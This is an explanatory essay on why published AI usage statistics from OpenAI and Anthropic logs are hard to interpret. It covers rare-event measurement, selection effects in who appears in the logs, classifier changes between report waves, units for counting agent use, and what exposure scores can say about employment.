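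An ordinary survey would struggle to measure how many people talk to ChatGPT about suicidal plans, because such conversations are rare. A sample of 10,000 weekly users would include about 15 people who had had one, and chance alone could easily produce a count anywhere from 8 to 25. Many people would also hide it from an interviewer. Health surveys can measure suicidal thoughts across the population, including among people who never use AI, but they would need a new question to find out who takes those thoughts to a chatbot, and the results would typically come out a year or more later.

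False alarms are a problem here too. In mid-2025, the average weekly user sent about 26 messages a week. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 20,000, and one flagged message were enough to count a user, it would wrongly flag about 0.13% of users every week, nearly as many as the published 0.15%. OpenAI may well use stricter rules or a second check, and its classifiers also miss people who express distress indirectly, so the true number could be higher or lower. A health service should still plan for many such conversations, but a small change in the percentage is much weaker evidence that people's distress has changed.

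The percentages also can't show whether ChatGPT makes anyone's distress better or worse, since people in crisis have always looked for someone to talk to and some now talk to a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to get closer to an answer by running classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveying more than 4,000 users. Signs of emotional engagement were concentrated in a small group of heavy users, which an average over all messages would hide. Very heavy use was also associated with signs of dependence in users' survey answers.

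In a four-week trial, nearly 1,000 people were randomly assigned to use a chatbot through text or different kinds of voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. The effects on well-being were mixed and depended partly on how people felt at the start. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to use it, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more.

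## Who is missing from the logs

The findings on tax questions, science and distress all describe people who already use AI, and mostly people who use one company's products. If these people differ systematically from everyone else in ways that matter to the question, the published figure will be misleading even when every label is correct. This is called a selection effect, and it can also occur when the uses in the data differ systematically from those the figure is supposed to describe.

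### Where people drop out

Non-users are the largest missing group. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports, from a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, that 62% of adults used generative AI in May 2026 and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. More than half of American workers therefore have no work conversations in any company's logs.

Many others use a rival's product. In the same survey in 2024, 73% of people who used AI at work said they used ChatGPT, 46% Gemini and 12% Claude, with some using several (Yin and Ogut, *Who Uses AI?*, 2026). Only about a third of workers used AI for their jobs at the time, so Claude's logs could have covered the work of roughly 4% of American workers. That share has probably grown since.

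When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the company that made it has no record of that use. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially serve China or Russia, so people there appear in their logs only if they get around the block, and then often as residents of another country.

Developers also leave some of their own customers out of their studies. The Economic Index's API data cover only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so they exclude requests from a hospital that reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their text after processing it and so can't sample it later. The table gives the sampling frames of the main conversation studies.

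| Study | What the sample could include | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, main sample | Messages from logged-in users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, May 15, 2024 to June 26, 2025 | Business, Enterprise and Education plans; users who state an age under 18 or opt out of training; deleted conversations; deactivated or banned accounts; use without logging in |
| Chatterji and colleagues, occupations | About 130,000 users of the same plans, up to July 31, 2025 | The same, plus everyone without a match in public job data |
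| Anthropic, January 2026 | Claude.ai and first-party API transcripts from November 2025 | Claude reached through cloud resellers |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and the first-party API, sampled daily | Claude reached through cloud resellers |
| Anthropic, linked survey | Claude users who answered the survey and had at least five sessions in the sample period | Infrequent users and people who did not respond |

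OpenAI's study of organisations covers only Enterprise accounts, so a small firm on the Business plan appears in neither that study nor the company's consumer study.

The smaller exclusions can shift OpenAI's percentages too. People probably delete conversations about a divorce more often than ones about a spreadsheet, which would lower the share for personal topics. Leaving out minors presumably lowers the share for homework, but that rule relies on the age users declare, so a 15-year-old who gives no age stays in the sample.

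The same exclusions affect OpenAI's estimate of how many work messages people send. Its count of 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025 covers everyone on a consumer plan, but the split between work and other uses comes from the restricted sample. If the excluded conversations made up 20% of all messages, and half of those excluded messages were for work, the true work share would be about 32% instead of 27%. People would then be sending over 100 million more work messages a day than the published estimate of 716 million.

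### How far the logs differ from the workforce

Yin and Ogut measure the skew with a representation ratio, written ψ (the Greek letter psi). For a given occupation and platform,

ψ = (occupation's share of the platform's conversations) / (occupation's share of employment).

A ratio of 1 means the occupation's tasks are as common in the logs as its workers are in the workforce. The table shows this ratio for broad occupational groups, calculated from their figures, with conversations from February 2026 and US employment from May 2024.

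| Group | Share of US employment | Share of Claude.ai conversations | Share of API conversations | ψ, Claude.ai | ψ, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Education and libraries | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
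| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Transport and moving goods | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Yin and Ogut write that the ratio spans a factor of 72 across all 22 groups, but computing and food preparation alone differ by a factor of about 120. The 72 matches a column in their appendix, where the ratio is 9.41 for computing and 0.13 for both transport and farming. But that column also lists building cleaning at 0.06, which would make the spread about 157. The column conflicts with the paper's main table too, because it lists education at 0.78, while the shares in the main table give 2.3. Going by the main table, the widest gap is between computing and transport, which differ by a factor of roughly 400 rather than 72.

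The gender mix of users differs greatly between products. Women were only 12% of the people whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their Claude usage, though that figure doesn't cover all Claude users, because people chose whether to answer and Anthropic dropped infrequent users. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among active ChatGPT users whose first names indicated gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the months after launch, but only 48% did by June 2025. They also found that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages from users who stated their age. A finding about how men and women use AI, or how students do, could depend heavily on which company's logs it comes from.

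Yin and Ogut estimate that Claude's usage data lean towards occupations with high pay and many graduates, and away from those with many Black or disabled workers. They infer this from the average make-up of each occupation, so it is not evidence about who the individual users are.

### Why more conversations do not help

Computing accounts for about 32% of Claude.ai conversations but 3.4% of employment, and a larger sample would not close that gap. Increasing a random sample from 1,000 conversations to a million would narrow the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 0.1, but the estimate would stay at about 32%.

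The statistician Xiao-Li Meng set out the general rule in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). For any dataset that covers part of a population,

dataset average − population average = ρ · √((1 − *f*) / *f*) · σ.

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the dataset, σ is the standard deviation of whatever is being measured, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the dataset. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. When people select themselves, even a tiny ρ makes estimates much less accurate if the population is large. Meng estimated that ρ was about 0.005 in size for people telling pollsters they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

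The correlation between working in computing and appearing in Claude's logs must be far stronger than that. The error would shrink if the logs included nearly everybody, because *f*, the share of the population in the logs, would approach 1. Analysing more conversations from the same users does not change *f*.

### Whether the skew changes conclusions about jobs

Economists turn conversation shares into exposure scores, which rate occupations by how much AI could affect them, and then check whether employment has fallen in the highest-scoring ones. Michelle Yin of Northwestern University and Burhan Ogut of the American Institutes for Research tested whether the answer depends on whose logs supply the score. They write the score for occupation *o* on platform *p* as

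*E*(*o*,*p*) = ψ(*o*,*p*) · *E*(*o*) + η(*o*,*p*) + *u*(*o*,*p*).

*E*(*o*) is the occupation's true exposure. The η term covers differences between the tasks that people in an occupation bring to the platform and the tasks that fill their working time, and *u* is random noise. If noise were the only problem, it would simply pull the estimated effect towards zero. But ψ tends to be high in the same occupations where AI is most useful, so the error is tied to exposure itself. In that case the estimate approaches

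β · λκ / (λ²κ + 1),

where β is the true effect, λ is how much the score rises on average when true exposure rises by one, and κ compares the variance of true exposure with the variance of everything else in the score. When κ is very large, a λ of 2 halves the estimated effect and a λ of 0.5 doubles it.

Yin and Ogut tested how much this matters using 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey, a large US household survey. Each record describes one person in one year between 2015 and 2024, and the records cover 553 occupations. Using a method called difference-in-differences, Yin and Ogut compared the change in employment after 2022 in higher-scoring occupations with the change in lower-scoring ones. They adjusted for occupation, state, year and personal characteristics such as age and education. They also put every score on a common scale, so doubling a score in every occupation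 would not change the estimate.

They ran the comparison with ten scores. Three are versions of observed exposure, Anthropic's measure of how much an occupation's tasks already appear in Claude usage. For each score, the table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the employment rate for an occupation that scores one standard deviation higher.

| Exposure score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
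|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Observed exposure, with February 2026 usage | −0.155 | −0.001 |
| Claude.ai shares, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Claude.ai shares, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.072 |
| Claude.ai shares, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| API shares, August 2025 | −0.144 | −0.062 |
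| API shares, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Microsoft Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Microsoft Copilot score, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

With all years included, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest among the eight scores without reweighting. Yin and Ogut's appendix shows that this ratio rises to 22 when the two reweighted scores are added, although they describe the 1.9-fold range as covering all ten.

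The source of the logs is only one possible reason for the 1.9-fold range. Most of the estimates have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04 points, and a test for differences among the ten employment estimates falls just short of conventional significance. The scores are also calculated differently. Five are plain conversation shares, three combine usage with ratings of what language models can do, and two use Microsoft's own measure of how applicable AI is to each occupation. The choice of calculation can reverse a trend. With plain Claude.ai shares, the estimated loss of employment nearly doubled between the December 2024 and February 2026 waves. When Yin and Ogut put each wave's usage into the observed exposure formula instead, the estimated loss fell from 0.113 to 0.083 points.

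The pandemic affects the estimates even more. Without data from 2020 and 2021, only two of the ten estimates remain statistically significant, and the one for observed exposure as published falls almost to zero. For six of the seven scores that Yin and Ogut checked, employment trends in high- and low-scoring occupations already differed before the period they treat as the AI era. The estimates are therefore poor evidence of AI's effect on employment, but they do support Yin and Ogut's more modest point that a standard analysis gives different answers with different logs.

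### The sign reversal

Using only Anthropic's data, Yin and Ogut built the observed exposure score separately from consumer and API conversations for three waves. The employment estimates were negative with the consumer scores (−0.076 to −0.098) and positive with the API scores (+0.015 to +0.055). The two channels share a vendor, a family of models and a classifier, so Yin and Ogut conclude that the difference comes from who uses each channel.

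The evidence for a real reversal is weak. None of the three API estimates differs significantly from zero, and the estimates using the plain API shares in the table above were clearly negative. Without 2020 and 2021, the consumer estimates are positive in all three waves, while the API estimates are negative in the first two and positive in the third. The two sets of regressions also cover different occupations, and for February 2026 the consumer version uses about 5.8 million records and the API version 4.5 million.

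A reversal doesn't follow from Yin and Ogut's formula either. Since κ can't be negative, the estimate can have the wrong sign only if λ is negative, that is, if the score tends to fall as true exposure rises. But they argue that API conversations lean even further than consumer ones towards the occupations where AI is most applicable, which should make λ positive for both.

### Reweighting to the workforce

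If ψ inflates an occupation's score, dividing the score by ψ should remove the inflation. When Yin and Ogut did this, the estimate for observed exposure shrank by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010, and the one for Copilot by 42%, from −0.191 to −0.110. They expected Copilot to change less because its mix of occupations is closer to the workforce's. But two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and the 93% figure is very imprecise. Given the standard error of the reweighted estimate, the shrinkage could plausibly be as little as about 30%, or large enough to change the estimate's sign. When the pandemic years are left out, the original effect and the shrinkage both disappear.

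Dividing by ψ may overcorrect as well. The highest published observed exposure score is 0.745, and ψ for computing is about 9.4. If Yin and Ogut's model held exactly, the true exposure of a computing occupation with that score would be about 0.08, which is implausibly low for programmers. The division also favours occupations that are rare in the logs. If an occupation's score stays the same while its share of conversations halves, its reweighted score doubles. After reweighting, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replace statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking. AI may well affect the three occupations that rise, but they rise partly because they employ many people and account for relatively few conversations.

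In a second test, Yin and Ogut used US government projections of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. An occupation one standard deviation higher on observed exposure had projected growth 0.70 percentage points lower over the decade, and reweighting reduced the gap to 0.38 points. When they tried other scores, Copilot's gave −1.50 points and ChatGPT's gave +1.74, although the public ChatGPT data distinguish only five broad groups of occupations. A score based on workers' own survey reports of using AI gave +1.67. That survey includes people who don't use AI, so the selection of users into platforms can't fully explain why the scores disagree on the sign. Using AI at work is different from having tasks that AI could do, and the two may be related to job growth in different ways.

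Yin and Ogut also imagine a government dividing a $10 billion retraining fund among occupations. If it divided the money in proportion to Claude.ai conversations, computing would get about $3.2 billion and food preparation about $70 million. If it used employment instead, computing would get about $340 million and food preparation about $880 million. Yin and Ogut calculate that allocating by conversations would direct 39% of the fund to occupations with above-median pay in which more than 60% of workers have a degree.

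This is a good warning against treating heavy use as a sign of need. But the alternative doesn't take AI into account, so it would allocate the same amount of money for a translator as for a roofer. Neither rule identifies the workers who most need retraining. Yin and Ogut present the exercise as an illustration, not a proposal.

### A task is not a job

ψ has a deeper problem as a measure of who uses a platform. Its denominator counts workers by job, but its numerator counts conversations by task, and a task label does not show the user's job.

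Managers show how misleading this can be. They made up 23% of the respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers hold about 7% of US jobs, so the survey suggests that they are overrepresented among Claude users by a factor of about three, while ψ suggests that they are underrepresented by nearly half. The survey is an imperfect guide, since managers may be more willing to answer and programmers may run more sessions each. But it seems very unlikely that managers are scarce in the logs, because in the 2024 national survey data that Yin and Ogut use, 47% of managers had used AI at work in the past week, the highest share of any group.

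The same problem weakens the claim that differences between users explain the results. An insurance company's staff might use the chat app to draft presentations and the API to process claims. The two channels would then show different occupational profiles even though the same company, and perhaps the same people, used both. When computing's share rose after the launch of Claude Code, programmers may have joined, or existing users in other jobs may have started writing software. Yin and Ogut's evidence shows that the mix of tasks in the logs can affect a result, but it can't distinguish a change in who the users are from a change in what they do.

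Yin and Ogut's own analysis attributes only part of the variation between waves to the mix of occupations. Reweighting removed 51% of the spread in the employment estimates, 32% in the wage estimates and 15% in the labour-force participation estimates. They attribute the rest to the tasks people bring within each occupation and to classification differences.

Task-based ratios still contain some information about users. In occupations with a higher ψ, more workers tend to report using AI, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.39 depending on the platform. About 30% of Anthropic's respondents had computing jobs, which is similar to the share of Claude.ai conversations that involved computing tasks (about 32%). The overrepresentation of computing is therefore probably real, but for other groups ψ may be too high or too low by a large factor.

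### What reweighting cannot repair

Even if a company knew every user's job, reweighting would treat the users in an occupation as typical of everyone in it. In the 2024 survey data, about 10% of food preparation workers had ever used AI at work. Giving more weight to those workers' conversations would mean using them to represent the other 90%, who may have different duties, less access to a computer or less interest in AI.

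This problem extends well beyond kitchens. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind the Equitable Growth article, found that in most of the occupations and tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of workers have adopted it. Exposure measures explain only about half of the variation in adoption across workers, and the paper also found that some people consistently use AI for more tasks than others who do similar work. Weighting each occupation correctly can't account for these differences between workers in the same occupation.

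Reweighting also cannot correct for conversations that the classifier has matched to the wrong task, because the new weights would go to the wrong occupations. Yin and Ogut cite a finding from the same survey research that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations count as editing written materials or documents, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list this task. Many of those conversations presumably come from people who edit their own emails and reports as a small part of other jobs. In the survey, the most common 5% of tasks account for 19% of AI use at work, compared with 57% in data based on conversations.

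Yin and Ogut acknowledge that their method does not correct for selection within occupations. They treat −0.14 and −0.01 as limits on the true employment effect, but this is valid only if the remaining selection biases the estimate in the same direction as the selection they removed. Checking this would require data on how a representative group of workers divides its time among the same task categories used in the logs.

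Weighting the logs cannot correct for the absence of people who contribute no conversations, including workers whom AI has already displaced. Yin and Ogut recommend linking usage logs to surveys that represent the whole workforce. Anthropic's linked survey does not represent the whole workforce because it reaches only Claude users.

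## Why one report is hard to compare with the next

A constant skew in usage data would do little to distort trends, and people mostly need trends to judge whether AI's spread is going well or badly. OpenAI invites researchers to use its October 2026 data to track changes over time.

A published share can change from one report to the next because the same people are using AI differently, because different people are using it, or because the company has changed its product, its model, or how it samples, labels or counts usage. A labour ministry would care if workers had started handing whole tasks to AI, but a switch of classifiers at Anthropic, which would not matter to the ministry, could change the percentage by the same amount.

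### How a total moves when nobody changes

Suppose 70% of coding sessions on a service count as automation, compared with 40% of other chats. If coding makes up 20% of use, the overall automation share is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. If coding grows to 40% of use, the share rises to 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%. Automation now appears to be the main way people use AI, even though its share within coding and within other chats hasn't changed.

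A publisher that releases the group figures lets readers separate the two effects. Write *w* for a group's share of all use and *s* for its automation share. Then

change in total = Σ (average *w*) · (change in *s*) + Σ (average *s*) · (change in *w*),

where the averages are over the two dates. The left-hand sum measures changed behaviour within groups, and here it is zero. The right-hand sum measures the changed mix, and here it is 70 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2 = 6 points.

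Anthropic found that between August 2025 and February 2026, computing's share of tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, as coding moved to Claude Code. In the example, a fall in coding from 20% to 10% of chats would lower the automation share from 46% to 43%. Programmers would be delegating more in another product, but a reader might conclude from the lower share that people had become warier of delegating.

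### Anthropic's automation figures, wave by wave

The table follows the split between augmentation and automation through six waves. Shares are for Claude.ai unless marked.

| Published (sample period) | Surfaces | Claude models at the time | Classifier | Augmentation / automation | Comparable with the wave before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (December 2024 and January 2025) | Claude.ai | Before 3.7 Sonnet | An earlier Claude model | 57% / 43%, later given as 56% / 41% | – |
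| March 2025 (February and March 2025) | Claude.ai | 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 3.7 | Only charted in later reports | Doubtful: new classifier |
| September 2025 (August 2025) | Claude.ai, API | Claude 4 models | Sonnet 4 | 47% / 49%; API 77% automation | Yes, using a rerun with Sonnet 3.7 (45% automation) |
| January 2026 (November 13–20, 2025) | Claude.ai, API | Just before Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 52% / 45%; API about 75% automation | No: new classifier, no published rerun |
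| March 2026 (February 5–12, 2026) | Claude.ai, API | Opus 4.5, with 4.6 just arriving | Same system, newer job codes | Augmentation up slightly | Yes for Claude.ai, with care; no for the API |
| June 2026 (daily, including April to early June) | Chat with Cowork; Claude Code; API | Mix differs by surface | Rebuilt pipeline | No overall split in the main text | No |

Anthropic first reported that 57% of conversations in its opening wave of data were augmentation and 43% were automation, but its January 2026 report gives 56% and 41% for the same data. The original figures probably leave out the roughly 3% of conversations that fit neither group. According to Anthropic's data documentation, in a copy on the data site Baselight, some calculations exclude unclassified records. The choice of baseline changes the trend, since automation had risen by November 2025 by two points from 43% or four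 points from 41%.

The August 2025 figures attracted attention because automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. Anthropic had also changed its classifier from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, so it labelled the August conversations with both and found 49% automation with Sonnet 4 and 45% with Sonnet 3.7. Using the older classifier halves the eight-point rise since the first wave and very probably eliminates automation's lead. Directive conversations, in which users hand over a whole task, still rose significantly with the older classifier, across a wide range of occupations, so some of the rise in automation was probably real.

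In November 2025, the measured share of automation fell back from 49% to 45%, a drop as large as the gap between the two classifiers in August. Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier this time and published no rerun. It suggested that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have made use more collaborative, and it concluded that the August spike had overstated how fast automation was growing. It also noted that changing the classifier tends to have only modest effects, but a modest effect of four points would explain the whole drop. If Sonnet 4.5 labels conversations much as Sonnet 3.7 did, automation did not fall that autumn.

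Anthropic points out that the shift towards augmentation occurred across a broad range of occupations. This is good evidence that a change in the mix of tasks did not cause it. It does not count against a change of classifier, though, because a classifier more likely to apply the augmentation label would raise augmentation's share in every occupation too.

For Claude.ai, the November and February data are the best pair to compare. An outside summary, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), describes the classification system as the same except for a move from 2010 to 2019 occupational codes, which affects comparisons between jobs more than the automation split. But the mix of users and uses changed. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, which Anthropic attributes partly to students' winter holidays and to casual users who signed up around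 February. Anthropic also found that people who had held an account for at least six months were much less likely to use Claude directively. New users would therefore tend to raise automation, so augmentation, which rose slightly overall, may have risen more among established users.

The API figures are harder to interpret. In the same report, Anthropic says that augmentation's share of API traffic rose slightly while automation's fell sharply. Both can be true only if a larger share of API records now fits neither category, which would suggest that categories designed for conversations are poorly suited to traffic from agents.

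Extrapolating from two waves of data is even riskier. Anthropic estimated from its August and November data that US states would reach equal Claude use per person in two to five years. This is risky partly because random errors look like convergence. A state whose August figure was too high by chance will tend to have a lower one in November. Anthropic tried to correct for this and warned that three months was a short period. After adding the February data, it changed its estimate to five to nine years.

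### From sample weeks to daily sampling

Anthropic's rebuilt pipeline solves one of these problems, the effect of the season on single-week samples. The sampled week can fall in term time in one wave and in the holidays in the next. A sample from the week of the US tax deadline would have made tax advice look like a far more important use of Claude than a sample from May. Of the earlier samples, only those from early 2025 and February 2026 come from roughly the same season, but different classifiers labelled them. With daily data, Anthropic can compare whole months and, from 2027, the same months in different years.

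The new series is very hard to compare with the old one, though. Anthropic now combines chat with Cowork and reports Claude Code separately. People probably delegate more to an office agent like Cowork than in a chat window, so adding it could raise the automation share even if chat users behaved as before. The definition of automation may also have changed. Anthropic's June example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation, is a user who asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual tone. Under Anthropic's earlier descriptions, that looks more like task iteration, which counts as augmentation.

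### The growth of personal use on ChatGPT

OpenAI's economists handled one trend much better. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of consumer ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. They then grouped users into cohorts by sign-up date and tracked each cohort over time. More than two thirds of the growth occurred within cohorts.

Newcomers' habits account for less than a third of the rise in the non-work share of messages, so the rise did not happen mainly because office workers adopted ChatGPT first and people with personal uses joined later. A change of classifier is also an unlikely cause, because Chatterji and colleagues applied the same classifiers to both years' messages. Work use grew too, but more slowly than other use. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) reproduces the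 paper's daily counts, in which work messages rose from 213 million to 716 million while other messages rose from 238 million to 1,911 million.

The decomposition does not show that individuals changed their habits, because a cohort's usage can change when some of its members leave. For example, a cohort might have two equally active halves, with work making up 80% of office workers' messages and 14% of everyone else's, or 47% overall. If half of the office workers switch from personal to company accounts, the cohort's work share falls to 36%, although nobody uses AI any less for work. Real cohorts may well have lost work messages this way, since the sample excludes business accounts. The decomposition also can't separate changes in what people want from changes in what ChatGPT offers. Someone who starts making birthday cards after an image tool appears adds to within-cohort growth.

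OpenAI has reported that people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks the longer they have had it, and that its user base is becoming more global and more diverse. Because users' behaviour and the mix of users are changing at the same time, any later comparison would need to separate the two effects.

Joining the 2025 paper to the newer Signals series would be a mistake. Work fell from 51.6% of consumer requests to 32.2% in Signals, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). That comparison begins in July 2024, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). The 2025 paper had work at 47% in June 2024 and 27% in June 2025. Signals therefore started almost five points higher than the paper's figure for the month before, so the apparent five-point recovery from 27% to 32.2%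 could be entirely a difference between the two methods.

The figures for information-seeking have the same problem. The paper reports that it rose from 14% to 24% of messages in a year, while Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports a smaller rise in the new data, to about 20%. Each series shows growth, but a chart that joined them would show a recent decline.

### When one prompt starts hours of work

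A conversation was a fairly stable unit of AI use when people typed a question, read the answer and typed another, but agents have made it less so. Suppose Ana has nine short chats with a model in a day, while Ben gives a coding agent one instruction, lets it run for three hours and checks the result. Agent use is then one in ten of their conversations but probably most of the total time.

| Unit | Ana's chats | Ben's agent | Agent's share |
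|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Users | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Tokens | 18,000 | 2,000,000 | 99% |
| Time the model runs | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 98% |
| Time the person spends | 18 minutes | 12 minutes | 40% |

All five answers are correct. If half of a country's Anas became Bens, a count of users would show a large change in how people work, while a count of conversations would mostly show a fall in activity.

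Conversation counts also depend on how engineers build the product. Claude Code splits a job into smaller API calls, and Anthropic labels each one as a distinct task. If a new version split jobs more finely, coding's share of API traffic would rise even if programmers asked for nothing more. This is another reason the employment estimates Yin and Ogut built on Claude's usage data could depend on which wave of it they used.

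Tokens are a better measure of computing cost than of value. In work conversations on chat and Cowork, Anthropic found that building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. Measured in tokens, one app therefore counts as much as at least 15 explanations. Higher-paid work tends to use more tokens, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many as conversations about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

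Counting users comes closest to how labour statistics work, and it prevents a few heavy accounts from dominating the total. But the count stops rising once most people have tried AI, even if they later delegate much more to it.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. Hours convey the scale of delegation far better than a count of sessions would, but these figures do not show that the agents did six times as much work as the staff. One employee can run several agents at once, and a faster model that finishes the same job in half the time would halve the agents' hours. Human attention may be the more useful quantity to follow. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week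 to read everything their agents produce.

### Keeping a series usable

Statistics offices also have to change their methods, and when they do, they run the old and new methods side by side for a period. A developer that changes a classifier should likewise label the same conversations with both versions and publish both results, as Anthropic did for August 2025. At the 2024 price that Tamkin and colleagues gave for running Clio, a second pass over a million conversations would cost about $500, so cost is not a good reason to skip it. The comparison has to cover the detailed categories as well as the total, because a new classifier may label coding the same way as the old one but label tutoring differently.

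If a developer relies only on overlaps, small errors can build up over several changes. A fixed reference sample guards against that. The developer would label one set of conversations by hand and run every new classifier on it. Since the conversations stay the same, any change in their measured automation share must come from the classifier. Privacy rules may prevent a company from keeping users' chats for years, but it could use public ones such as WildChat or ask users for permission. A sample from 2024 would contain almost no long agent sessions, so the developer would need to add a new batch every year or so and keep the old ones.

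Changes to products and units need the same care. When Anthropic combined chat with Cowork, it could have kept publishing figures for chat alone beside the new total. Publishing user counts and total volumes alongside the shares would show whether a use's share fell because that use declined or because other uses grew. A new classifier needs only one week of overlap with the old one, but a new sampling method needs a full year, because the difference between the old and new figures may change between term time and the holidays.

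## What usage figures can say about jobs and productivity

Even a consistent series of usage data would measure only the use of AI, and several things must happen before that use changes a job. Suppose a paralegal who spends a quarter of her week summarising contracts starts giving that task to Claude. Her job changes only if the summaries are good enough to use, they save time even after she checks them, and her firm does something different with that time. The firm might move her to client work or hire one fewer trainee next year. It might also cut its prices, attract more clients and hire a second paralegal.

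| Step | What the logs contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Her requests and Claude's replies | Her use of other products |
| Success | Complaints, corrections, thanks | Whether the summaries were right |
| Time saved | How long the conversation took | How long she would have taken alone, and her checking afterwards |
| Reorganisation | At most, a change in what she asks for | Who now does which work |
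| Hiring and wages | Nothing | The firm's staff numbers, vacancies and pay |

Productivity gains from AI often don't lead to large changes in how companies are organised or in workers' jobs and pay. In *AI and jobs*, a research review, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, yet traditional companies often reorganised very little. In Denmark, the effects on workers' jobs and pay were smaller than 1%.

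### Observed exposure

Economists have usually measured a job's exposure to AI by asking what AI could do. The best-known score, β, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, gives a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that such scores measure whether automation is feasible and leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine how soon it happens.

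In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic added usage data to the calculation. Their measure, observed exposure, counts a task as covered if it is feasible according to β and Claude's logs contain enough work-related use for it. Automated use gets full weight and augmented use gets half. A job's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. If a worker spends half her time on tasks that people fully automate with Claude, a fifth on tasks where they only collaborate with it, and the rest on uncovered tasks, her job scores 50% + 10% = 60%.

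Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. Computing and mathematical jobs, for example, score 94% on theoretical exposure but only 33% on observed exposure. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have an observed exposure of zero.

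That is probably true, but the gap exaggerates it. If programmers used Claude for every task they have, but always collaboratively, their job would score only 50%. The measure also misses use of other companies' models. Authorising drug refills, for example, has a β of 1 but did not appear in Claude's logs, and a pharmacy chain could be automating it with a different model.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower, which implies growth about 4.5 points lower for programmers than for cooks over the decade. Yin and Ogut found that reweighting Claude's data to match the workforce roughly halves this relationship. β alone showed no such relationship. The projections are fairly weak support for the measure because they are themselves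 forecasts. Government analysts may have lowered their projections for the same jobs because they too expected AI to affect them, and Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that past projections added little beyond what extending existing trends would have predicted.

They also looked at what had already happened, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had risen slightly relative to workers with zero exposure, but the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. That is enough to detect a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%, but the test could easily miss a change smaller than one point.

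Unemployment is also a poor measure of slower hiring. A graduate who never gets a first job has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and may go back to university instead of looking for work. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs each month. Entry into the most exposed occupations was 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. They found no such fall among older workers.

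### Young workers in exposed occupations

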